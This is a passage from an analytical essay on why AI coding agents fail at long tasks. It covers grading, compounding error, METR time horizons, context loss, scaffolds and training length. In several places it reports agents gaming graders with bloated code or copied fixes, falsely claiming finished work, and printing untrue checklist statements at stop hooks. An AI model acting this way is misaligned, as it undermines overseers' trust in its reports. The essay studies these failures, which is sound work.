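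Short episodes don't explain some of the faults well. A patch that doesn't fix the bug, or breaks something else, is already wrong when submitted, so an agent has reason to avoid it even if it doesn't care what happens later. Untidy code is more ambiguous. Maintainers object to it partly because it makes later changes harder, so training that ignores later changes might produce it. But a maintainer who rejects untidy code is predicting that difficulty, and a grader could predict it too.

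METR's results can't show how Anthropic and OpenAI graded these models in training. If their graders already penalised untidy code, something else must explain why it persisted.

### Experiments that changed the grader

The Qwen Team tested the effect of grading more directly in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). They trained a model to build web pages and compared three AI judges as the source of reward. Two of the judges could inspect only source code or fixed screenshots. Under these, the model learned to write ever longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. The third judge assessed what happened when software clicked through the page in a live browser. With that reward, code length stayed stable and the model did better on the test tasks.

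A second experiment dealt with bug fixes. A reward based only on tests depends on the final state of the code, so an agent that finds the published fix online earns the full reward. The team added a monitor that examined each attempt's full record and penalised such shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40 to 61 per cent, and the share solved with a flagged shortcut fell from 29 per cent to under 1 per cent.

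These are a developer's results on its own models, and the monitor that supplied the penalty was also used to judge which solutions were clean, so an agent that had only learned to evade the monitor would look clean too. Still, both experiments changed behaviour by changing what the grader could detect. Neither varied episode length, so they don't show how much episode length also matters. The team also argues that no fixed grader stays adequate as a model improves, because the model keeps finding new ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

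### Costs that only later work reveals

Better grading at the end of a short episode can't catch every problem. Suppose an agent writes a shop's software so that it stores prices without a currency. The tests pass and the code is easy to read. The missing currency becomes a problem when the shop begins to sell abroad, but a reviewer who doesn't know about that plan has no reason to object.

Suppose two patches look equally clean, but one adds 0.3 units of work, in the units of the patch example, to each of nine later changes, or 2.7 in all, and the other adds nothing. If the two kinds are equally common, a reviewer who can't tell them apart can at best deduct the average, 1.35, from both. The agent then has no reason to prefer the better patch. To tell them apart, someone has to attempt the later changes or have seen enough similar cases to recognize the signs.

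Experienced reviewers know many of the signs, and a developer could train a grader to recognise them. But the agent would then be learning to get a good predicted score, which is easier to fake than the success of a later change. The web-page experiment shows how a model can raise such a score without improving the work.

METR's two studies can't measure this hidden harm, because the reviewers judged each patch as it stood and nobody built on it. The maintainers may have accepted some patches that would have caused trouble later and rejected some that would have been harmless. In its August 2025 study, METR raised the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less once AI agents do the later work, though it thought this somewhat unlikely.

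Developers can also delay the grading without making the agent work longer. The Qwen Team collected conversations between software engineers and a coding assistant, and used a model to rate the assistant's previous work based on each engineer's reply. Excluding the opening requests, 20 per cent of the ratings were negative, 3.5 per cent positive and the rest neutral. Training on these ratings improved results on five internal benchmarks. This lengthens the training horizon, but only to the end of the conversation, so it will usually miss a fault that surfaces a month later.

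## The case that agents lack the ability

An agent trained with a perfect grader on week-long episodes would still make some mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. On this view, agents fail at long tasks because they aren't reliable enough, and the length of training episodes matters only if it changes their reliability.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task takes H steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is

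p^H

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task in about 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it completes about 90 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with probability s:

H_s = ln s / ln p

If each step succeeds independently and any error fails the task, an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement would be only 0.9 percentage points.

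The formula assumes that every step has the same, independent risk of error and that the agent never fixes its errors. If an agent that errs on 1 per cent of steps notices and fixes nine errors in ten, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, as it would if the agent made a tenth as many errors. Real agents recover from some errors. METR read samples of agents' runs for its original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and reported that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

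### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data. He measured length in human time and supposed that an agent has a constant rate of failure, λ, for each minute a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is p^H with minutes in place of steps. Such an agent has a half-life, which METR's 50% time horizon measures. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

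Setting S(t) equal to a success rate q gives a time horizon of −ln q / λ. In the ratio of two horizons, λ cancels:

T_80 / T_50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

So any agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

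A constant failure rate fitted the human results less well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, but he halved the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) They actually succeeded on more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve may combine people of differing skill.

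### Time horizons of newer models

Newer models depart further from Ord's prediction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, for which Ord's ratio predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours. METR's 80% horizon is 76 minutes, after a correction for noise that METR says raised it by 9%, so the uncorrected figure must be about 70 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*, also from METR, reports a similar gap for that model on METR's older set of tasks.

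| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 3 h 51 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 76 min | 2 h 27 min | 0.17 |

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon means the curve is flat, with success falling slowly as tasks get longer. Part of the flatness comes from occasional failures on tasks that should be very easy. A steep curve would predict almost no such failures, so a few of them can flatten METR's whole curve. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, a ratio of roughly a quarter.

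Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Correcting for the noise raises the ratio only to 0.17, and METR warns against relying on the correction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts just 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and a statistician who works with METR has said that only about 5 of the 30 longest have measured human times rather than estimates. The 12-hour figure is therefore uncertain, but neither adjustment alone raises the ratio to 0.32.

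### Same length, different difficulty

A flat curve can arise when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the agent. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for a certain agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. On 44-minute tasks, the agent succeeds at about 60 per cent of the hard ones and over 99 per cent of the easy ones, which averages 80 per cent. On 4.9-hour tasks, it succeeds at 3 per cent of the hard ones and 97 per cent of the easy ones, which averages 50 per cent. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is therefore 0.15, although the failure rate within each task is constant. As tasks get longer, average success falls quickly at first because the agent fails more of the hard tasks, then slowly because it still completes most of the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

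Repeated runs provide more direct evidence. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would agree on only one task in 32, but they agreed on about two-thirds of the tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as an average task 4.7 times as long. Some of this variation in difficulty must come from the poorly estimated human times, which Moss treats as exact.

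A flat curve could also mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k to Ord's model:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls with time when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and 0.37 for people. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord, who withdrew his constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

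However, the shape of the curve alone can't show that failure rates fall during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of METR's type can come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For both Opus models, the ratio is well below a quarter. The tasks that agents complete at twelve hours are disproportionately the easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if no agent becomes more reliable partway through a task.

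Zhao then used repeated runs to look for a falling failure rate within tasks and found no evidence of one. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results are evidence against both a constant and a falling rate, which suggests that the rate rises during at least part of a task. The newer data don't show this when limited to tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length, which the data can't confirm.

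### Slips and missing skills

The repeated runs suggest a different version of the ability view. An agent that fails a task every time may lack a skill the task requires, since another attempt would often correct a slip. A longer task is more likely to require a skill the agent lacks. If each extra hour of human work adds the same chance of requiring one, the success rate falls with length exactly as in Ord's model, even though the agent's result on any given task never changes.

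But consistent failure doesn't prove that a skill is missing. An agent that had learned in training to skip full tests of its programs would fail every time on tasks where those tests were needed to find a fault. Explicitly telling the agent to run the tests would help distinguish a missing skill from an unused one. If it then succeeded, it already had the skill and wasn't using it.

### Errors that lead to more errors

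Task length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data because longer tasks usually involve different work. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making one easy task longer. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

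Almost every model tested got the first step right nearly every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made at least one mistake in more than half its attempts. At a constant 99 per cent accuracy per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding wrong answers lowered it further. They use the term "self-conditioning" for this effect, in which a model's own earlier errors make later ones more likely. It may happen because models learn to continue text in the style of what came before.

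Models with over 200 billion parameters handled the longer text almost perfectly when the record of earlier answers was correct, but errors in that record still made them worse. Asking models to verify their own answers only partly solved the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models that answered directly.

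Reasoning also let models handle many more steps in a single turn. Even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. When reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the p^H formula, that is roughly one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These are 2025 models, and leading agents now reason before acting, so this kind of self-conditioning may no longer matter much. But an agent can safely ignore its earlier answers only if they don't affect the next step. The experiment counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. In a codebase, however, an agent's earlier mistakes become part of the program it must change later. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including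 WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Zhao proposes a test closer to real agent work. Researchers would repeatedly run an agent on increasingly long portions of the same task, sometimes inserting errors. This would help show whether agents fail because their own mistakes mislead them, because they can't recover, or because some tasks are harder than others. Developers could also use the test to compare models trained on short and long episodes. If both recovered equally badly from an inserted error, training on longer episodes alone would be unlikely to fix the problem.

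### Why a failed task becomes a claim of success

An error at step 60 can explain why a program doesn't work, but not why an agent with hours left reports that the program is finished instead of running more tests or saying that it isn't sure. The p^H formula predicts how often an agent fails and doesn't cover what the agent reports afterwards.

One reply is that judging one's own work is also an ability, and an agent may miss an error because of the same gap in knowledge that caused it. If the agent that succeeds in 37 per cent of its attempts recognises half of its failures and never mistakes a success for a failure, it reports success on the 37 per cent that worked and on another 31.5 per cent that didn't. About 46 per cent of its claims of success are then false, even though it honestly reports every failure it notices.

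If the agent's success rate rises to 90 per cent and it still recognises only half of its failures, the share of false claims falls to about 5 per cent. A stronger model can therefore seem more honest on the same tasks without being better at judging its work. To compare models' honesty fairly, researchers should give each one tasks it completes about half the time.

This reply explains errors that the agent doesn't notice, but not the case in which Greenblatt's agent noticed that a set-up script had failed and still told him the job was done. It also doesn't easily explain why agents so often admitted, as soon as he asked, that they had left out part of the work. His question may have prompted them to check for the first time, but that would mean they had the ability and hadn't used it.

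Researchers could test this explanation by giving an agent a fresh session and time to run the patches it had reported as finished, then asking which are broken. If it can't tell, its false reports may reflect poor judgement. If it can, a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

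## The case that context and scaffolding are the limit

If a fresh session could find the faults in patches that an earlier session had reported as finished, the model would have had the ability to find them. That wouldn't prove that training had taught it not to look, because the fresh session also starts with an empty context window, while the earlier session's window held hours of commands, error messages and abandoned ideas, or a summary of them. On this view, how carefully the model works depends on what its window contains and on the software that controls when it may stop.

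### How instructions get lost

An agent can overlook an instruction that is still in its context window. A user might say at the start that the program's public interface must not change, and 600,000 tokens later the model has to find that sentence among everything else in the window. In MRCR v2, a retrieval test, the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores of 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, 36.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 at between 512,000 and 1 million, and 24.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at 1 million. All three were sold as having windows of a million tokens. These scores may also overstate how well the models would do as agents, since the test prompt tells the model what to look for and nobody reminds an agent in the middle of a job.

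Compaction can remove the instruction altogether. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that summarising or trimming a session means deciding irreversibly what to keep, when it is hard to know what later steps will need. Small losses add up. Suppose a session produces 2 million tokens and each compaction keeps a given instruction with probability 0.95. A 200,000-token window needs about nine compactions, so the instruction survives with probability

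0.95^9 ≈ 0.63

With a 1-million-token window, the session needs only one compaction, and each instruction has a 0.95 probability of surviving. If the user gave ten such instructions and each is lost independently, all ten survive in about 1 per cent of sessions with the small window and 60 per cent with the large one. A scaffold can prevent this loss by copying the original request back in after every compaction, but that doesn't restore facts the agent discovered during the session.

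Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, saw such losses when it relied on a model's own notes instead of the company's summaries. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, that performance fell, and that the model didn't detect what was missing. Anthropic's hosted service stores the full record of a session outside the window so that the agent can reread it, but this helps only if something prompts the agent to do so.

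Starting a new session can also lead an agent to claim completion too early, even if it learned no bad habit in training. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* covers jobs that span many context windows, where each new session begins with no memory of the last. According to ericfode's summary of the post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents in later sessions would see the existing progress and wrongly declare the whole project finished. Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent break the specification into a list of tasks and another work through the list one feature at a time, leaving notes for the next session.

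### Hurrying near the limit

Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to treat its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model's estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. A prompt at the start of the conversation didn't stop this, so Cognition added reminders at both the start and the end.

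Another fix worked better. Cognition enabled the model's 1-million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. At 150,000 tokens, the agent would have had the same amount of text in context under either setting, but with the larger window it would have appeared to have more room left. The amount of text therefore can't by itself have caused the model to rush. Cognition describes the fix for only one model and gives no figures.

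The early stops Greenblatt reported resemble this hurry. Opus 4.5 often stopped just short of its 200,000-token limit, and Opus 4.6 often stopped at roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens out of 1 million.

The agent's work may get worse as the text gets longer, until it loses track of what remains and concludes that it has finished. This would explain the Opus 4.5 stops as well as a learned tendency to avoid truncation does, because the window is fullest just before it runs out. The decline could also explain the Opus 4.6 stops if it starts well before 1 million tokens, and the learned tendency could explain them if the training limits were shorter than the window. Opus 4.6 might also have underestimated its remaining room, as Sonnet 4.5 did, though the error would have to be several hundred thousand tokens. In Greenblatt's scaffold, Opus 4.6 usually stayed away from the limit, partly because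 it stopped first, so he couldn't tell whether it would have behaved worse closer to the end.

Developers could try Cognition's fix on such a model by telling it that it has a larger context window and changing nothing else. If the agent then stopped at a different point, it would be responding to the amount of context it appeared to have. The test wouldn't show why it responded that way. The model could have learned to hurry from training attempts that failed when they overran, but it might also hurry simply because it has information that the session will end.

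Anthropic gives a different account of Opus 4.5 in a March 2026 engineering post on scaffolds for building applications. It calls the hurrying "context anxiety", as Cognition does. Compaction alone wasn't enough to stop it in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent carries on with a shortened history, so Anthropic used context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context window and a written handover. Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and Anthropic dropped the resets.

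The two accounts of Opus 4.5 may both be accurate. Anthropic's agents built web applications one feature at a time, and a separate agent tested each feature and sent back work that fell short. Greenblatt's jobs were large and loosely specified. Smaller pieces of work would give an agent fewer chances to stop early, and a tester that returned unfinished work would hide some of the remaining early stops. If so, the scaffold explains much of the difference between the accounts, since the model was the same. Newer models may also stop early less often. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional piece, describes Cognition trusting Claude Fable 5 to work through the night.

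### Stopping rules

A scaffold also determines when a task counts as finished. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a script that reruns the agent until its output contains a fixed phrase announcing completion. This keeps the agent working after it would otherwise have stopped, but the script relies on the agent's own claim that the task is complete.

Suppose that on each pass over an unfinished job, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of finishing and saying so, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly saying that it has finished. Otherwise the script runs it again. The share of loops that end on a false claim is

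0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1/3

and allowing more passes doesn't change it. If a reviewer sends back 80 per cent of the false claims and none of the true ones, the share falls to 0.02/0.22, or about 9 per cent.

Greenblatt built up his own rules in stages, mostly for Opus 4.5, after finding that mild measures failed:

| Change to the scaffold | Effect | What it didn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to be thorough and resist stopping early | Little | The agent often ignored them |
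| A checklist to complete before exit | Some improvement | The agent fixed a few problems, then skipped the remaining steps |
| A second agent to review the work | Further improvement | The first agent made excuses for what was missing |
| A stop hook, which blocks the exit until the agent prints a statement that it has completed the checklist | The agent followed the checklist much better | It sometimes printed the statement when it wasn't true |
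| An outer planning agent that splits up the work and adds a task for anything missing | More of the work got done | Misleading reports still fooled some reviewers |

He then had to close loopholes. The agent would document a problem or leave it for "future work" instead of fixing it, and he had to insist that it restart the checklist from the top after each fix. The agent also used any hint that speed mattered, or any stated budget, as an excuse to stop. He suggests setting budgets higher than one otherwise would. A scaffold that displays a budget to save money could therefore cause some of the early stops that its users blame on the model.

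The full set of measures mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but made runs slower and output bloated. It didn't transfer well to the next model, Opus 4.6, which spent so long on unproductive checklist steps that a very thorough list did more harm than good. Without one, however, the model often skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter list, with a separate agent to review the result and, often, a new worker with a fresh context window to finish the job.

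A fresh worker often helped, which fits the context view. But the fresh worker also received a smaller and clearer job, which would make success more likely for any agent. The false statements at the stop hook are harder to explain by context. The hook showed the agent the condition for leaving just before it left, so the agent can't have lost that instruction somewhere in the preceding 100,000 tokens.

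### Planners and testers

Anthropic's post compares Opus 4.5 working alone with the same model inside a larger scaffold. Each received a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The agent working alone produced an application that looked about right, but its game didn't respond to the controls. The larger scaffold produced a playable game. It added a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten rounds of work, and an evaluator, which clicked through the running program and failed any round that fell below a set standard. Before each round, the building agent and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, which came to 27 criteria for the level editor.

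The larger scaffold cost over 20 times as much, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of good organisation from that of more computation. It also covers only one pair of runs. The evaluator needed several rounds of correction before it was useful. At first it would find a real fault, conclude that the fault didn't matter, and approve the work. Anthropic still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

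When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the rounds of work, and the new model still worked coherently for over two hours while building a music-production program. The evaluator still found central features missing. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and at the second inspection the record button switched on and off without recording. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth using only on work beyond what the model does reliably alone. How much scaffolding an agent needs therefore depends partly on its ability, and a better model can fix faults that a better scaffold would also fix.

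### Accumulated state

A long session leaves behind files, variables and half-finished results as well as context. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well agents handle them. Each of its 68 tasks is a series of requests, 33 on average, about one dataset. An agent might be asked to rank film markets, try a different cut-off for one question only, then return to the scores as they were before an earlier penalty. The code environment persists throughout, and on average a request depends on results from 11 turns earlier.

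The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48 per cent of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request in the late stages than in the early ones, although they were allowed up to 40 for every request. The researchers suggest that agents therefore explored and checked less, so early errors went unnoticed.

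An agent may take fewer steps on later requests because it can reuse tables it has already built, not because it is rushing. Later requests are also often harder because they combine more earlier results, which would lower accuracy even if the agent kept checking its work as carefully as before. Agents that took more steps didn't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and GPT-5.4 only 69, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher.

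Between 52 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 69 per cent (Kimi K2.6) of failures came from mishandling the task's history rather than from ordinary mistakes in coding or reasoning. In the largest group, the step itself was correct but used a wrong earlier result. Failures to recall or use earlier information were less common. A larger context window would help with forgotten information but wouldn't correct a wrong result that the agent had already saved.

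Xu and colleagues then cleared the code environment once, partway through each task, while leaving the conversation in place. The reset helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been getting under 70 per cent of the later requests right, but did substantial harm on tasks where it had been doing better. The researchers attribute this to the reset removing both corrupted and useful results. Chance could account for part of the pattern, because they sorted tasks by the same scores that they then compared with the reset runs. Tasks that had scored unusually low or high by luck would tend to move back towards their average on any second run. The experiment also did not test clearing the context window, which stayed as full as before.

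Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) varied the context in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. Depending on the condition, the agent either kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next or started afresh each time.

All five agents reached a first valid solution sooner when they kept their state, and Kimi K3 did so 9.2 minutes sooner. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, they led the fresh agents by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the average lead was 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final solutions, by 7.6 points. The other four were within a point of their fresh counterparts.

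An accumulated history therefore doesn't always harm an agent's work. At this scale it mostly saved time, though it could also mislead. In a separate test that carried over only agents' notes on earlier experiments, some very specific notes kept Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of model. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. About two hours of work is also short for a deployment, and Qin and colleagues leave the effects of compaction to later research.

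### Losses in short conversations

The way information arrives can affect a model's performance even when there is very little of it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39 per cent lower than when the model received everything at once, even though the scoring rule favoured the conversations. A model could answer after every turn and keep its best score.

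The models' scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 15 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, so they had become much less consistent but not much less capable. They tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too soon, and keep relying on it after new information showed it was wrong. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns, so a nearly full context window can't be the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model infers, which the model has to keep updating as the requests change.

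Laban's team has since tested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss in accuracy shrank only from 39 to 33 per cent, although some models lost just 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The team recommends asking the model to summarise all requests so far and starting a new conversation from the summary, much like Anthropic's context reset. The tested conversations had no long stretches of independent work, so the results apply mainly to agents whose users add or correct requirements along the way. An agent that receives a complete specification and then works alone for six hours doesn't face this problem.

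### Stops with room to spare

The context view is strongest where changing the window or the scaffold changed the same model's behaviour, as with Sonnet 4.5's apparent limit, or where a new session had no information about what remained to be done. It also plausibly explains why a model breaks instructions late in a session that has been compacted several times. Opus 4.6's stops are a borderline case, since a model's use of long text may degrade well before its official limit.

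Context and scaffolding explain much less when an agent stops early in a session that has never been compacted, with most of its window free and no visible budget. Greenblatt sometimes saw Opus 4.5 leave work unfinished before it was near its limit, though usually after it had already done a lot. In METR's review, maintainers found faults in patches for small, single issues, where the agents are unlikely to have run short of context. The agent that did not report a failed set-up script described the failure as soon as Greenblatt asked.

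Context limits also make it hard to explain which parts of a task agents skip. If agents skipped parts because they lost track of instructions in a long text, the omissions should depend on where each instruction appeared and how long ago the agent had read it. Greenblatt found instead that agents mostly skipped the parts that were difficult and hard for a program to check. Lack of ability could explain why they skipped difficult parts, and weak grading could explain why they skipped parts where an omission was least likely to be noticed.

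## Does training on short tasks carry over to longer ones?

An agent trained only on short tasks may still have learned everything a long task requires, if the long task consists of steps it has already practised and it just has to keep going. If the long task also requires something that short ones don't, such as keeping track of results from hours earlier, the agent won't have learned that from short training. Several groups have tested this by changing the length of tasks or episodes in training and measuring how often the model succeeds.

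### The same puzzle with more moves

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, kept the decision rules and the type of reasoning the same and changed only the number of actions a task needed. In Sudoku, one of their tasks, a 9×9 grid with 45 empty cells takes more moves to fill than one with 20, but each move follows the same rules.

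According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short index entry on the study, the other tasks were the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and the simulated shop WebShop. The main model was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. The researchers also checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model and on commercial models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

Increasing task length alone destabilised training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an online summary of the study, describes how training went from steady improvement to sudden collapse as the tasks got longer. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

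The exploration problem is that a model can't learn from success on a task if it never succeeds. If it fills each cell correctly 90 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the puzzle, the p^H formula gives it a 12 per cent chance of solving a 20-cell puzzle and less than a 1 per cent chance with 45 cells. With eight attempts per puzzle, at least one succeeds about 65 per cent of the time at 20 cells but only 7 per cent of the time at 45. When all eight fail, they all have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. Other long tasks can also yield few useful attempts. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), ordinary outcome rewards left about 0.2 per cent of attempts usable for training, compared with about 95 per cent under the paper's method.

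Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a result. Training on a failed attempt with 44 correct moves and one mistake makes all 45 moves less likely, because every move in the attempt gets the same advantage. Each failure on a longer puzzle therefore penalises more good moves.

Kim and colleagues reduced the number of decisions by using macro actions, which bundle several moves into one. In Sudoku, for example, the agent might fill three cells per turn instead of one. They also tried rewarding the agent for reaching subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block. The lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these changes made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, Rush Hour and web navigation. According to WisPaper, macro actions worked better when the model chose how many moves to bundle than when the number was fixed.

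Macro actions make early successes more common only when some of the errors come from taking a turn, perhaps from misreading the grid, rather than from the cells themselves. A model that fills in one cell per turn and is right 90 per cent of the time solves under 1 per cent of 45-cell puzzles. With three cells per turn, a puzzle takes 15 turns, and if each turn is still right 90 per cent of the time, the model solves about 21 per cent. But if its error rate per cell stays the same, each turn is right only 73 per cent of the time, and the model's chance of solving the puzzle doesn't change.

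When the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again during training, training eventually collapsed, according to labindex. The rules of the task hadn't changed, which suggests that the number of decisions caused the instability.

The training method matters too. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. On the 15-move puzzles, agents trained with a version of GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, while agents trained with the paper's alternative method stayed close to the shortest solution. Task length may be a bottleneck mainly for the training methods that developers now use most.

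### How far the Sudoku result reaches

Kim and colleagues use the term horizon generalisation for success on tasks that need more steps than any task in training. They found it in models trained with a reduced horizon. According to WisPaper, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. They had much more trouble when a puzzle required a technique that wasn't in their training.

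WisPaper argues that stable training on shorter puzzles helps with longer ones because it makes each step more accurate. By the p^H formula, a model that solves 80 per cent of 30-cell puzzles will solve about 72 per cent of 45-cell puzzles if its accuracy per cell stays the same, so this increase in length is a mild test. At forty times the training length, which is roughly the gap between the open training recipes and a thirty-hour deployment, the same model would succeed about once in 7,500 attempts. However well its accuracy carried over, an agent would have to catch and fix its own mistakes to work reliably for that long.

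In this study, reducing the horizon means using macro actions to cut the number of decisions, not ending the episode earlier. The reward still depends on the finished puzzle, so every consequence of a move falls within the episode. The study therefore gives no reason to think that a developer can safely end an episode before those consequences occur.

Subgoals reward the agent before it finishes the puzzle. They can work in Sudoku because each cell in a proper puzzle has only one correct digit, so checking a block against the solution catches every mistake that would cause trouble later. Software rarely has a check like that. The shop program that stores prices without a currency, for example, would pass every subgoal until the shop began to sell abroad.

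### Accuracy beyond the trained length

A model's accuracy per step can fall on longer tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment on a Qwen3 model of the size that Kim and colleagues mainly used. The researchers trained it on correct examples of four-step workflows instead of using reinforcement learning. The model then completed every four-step test task, but only 25 per cent of the eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones.

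Compounding errors can't fully explain this. The researchers also gave the model a correct record of all earlier actions and asked only for the next one. Beyond the fourth step, it chose correctly 69 per cent of the time in eight-step tasks and 50 per cent in sixteen-step tasks. It did better when trained on tasks as long as those in the test.

The longer workflows also gave the model more and larger files and results to handle, so the number of steps may not have caused the whole decline. But agents on real projects also face more steps and more material together. Success on longer Sudoku puzzles is weak evidence that training on single bug fixes prepares an agent for a day of linked ones, because each change to a program has to fit the earlier changes, while the rules of Sudoku stay the same throughout a puzzle.

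### Chains of short problems

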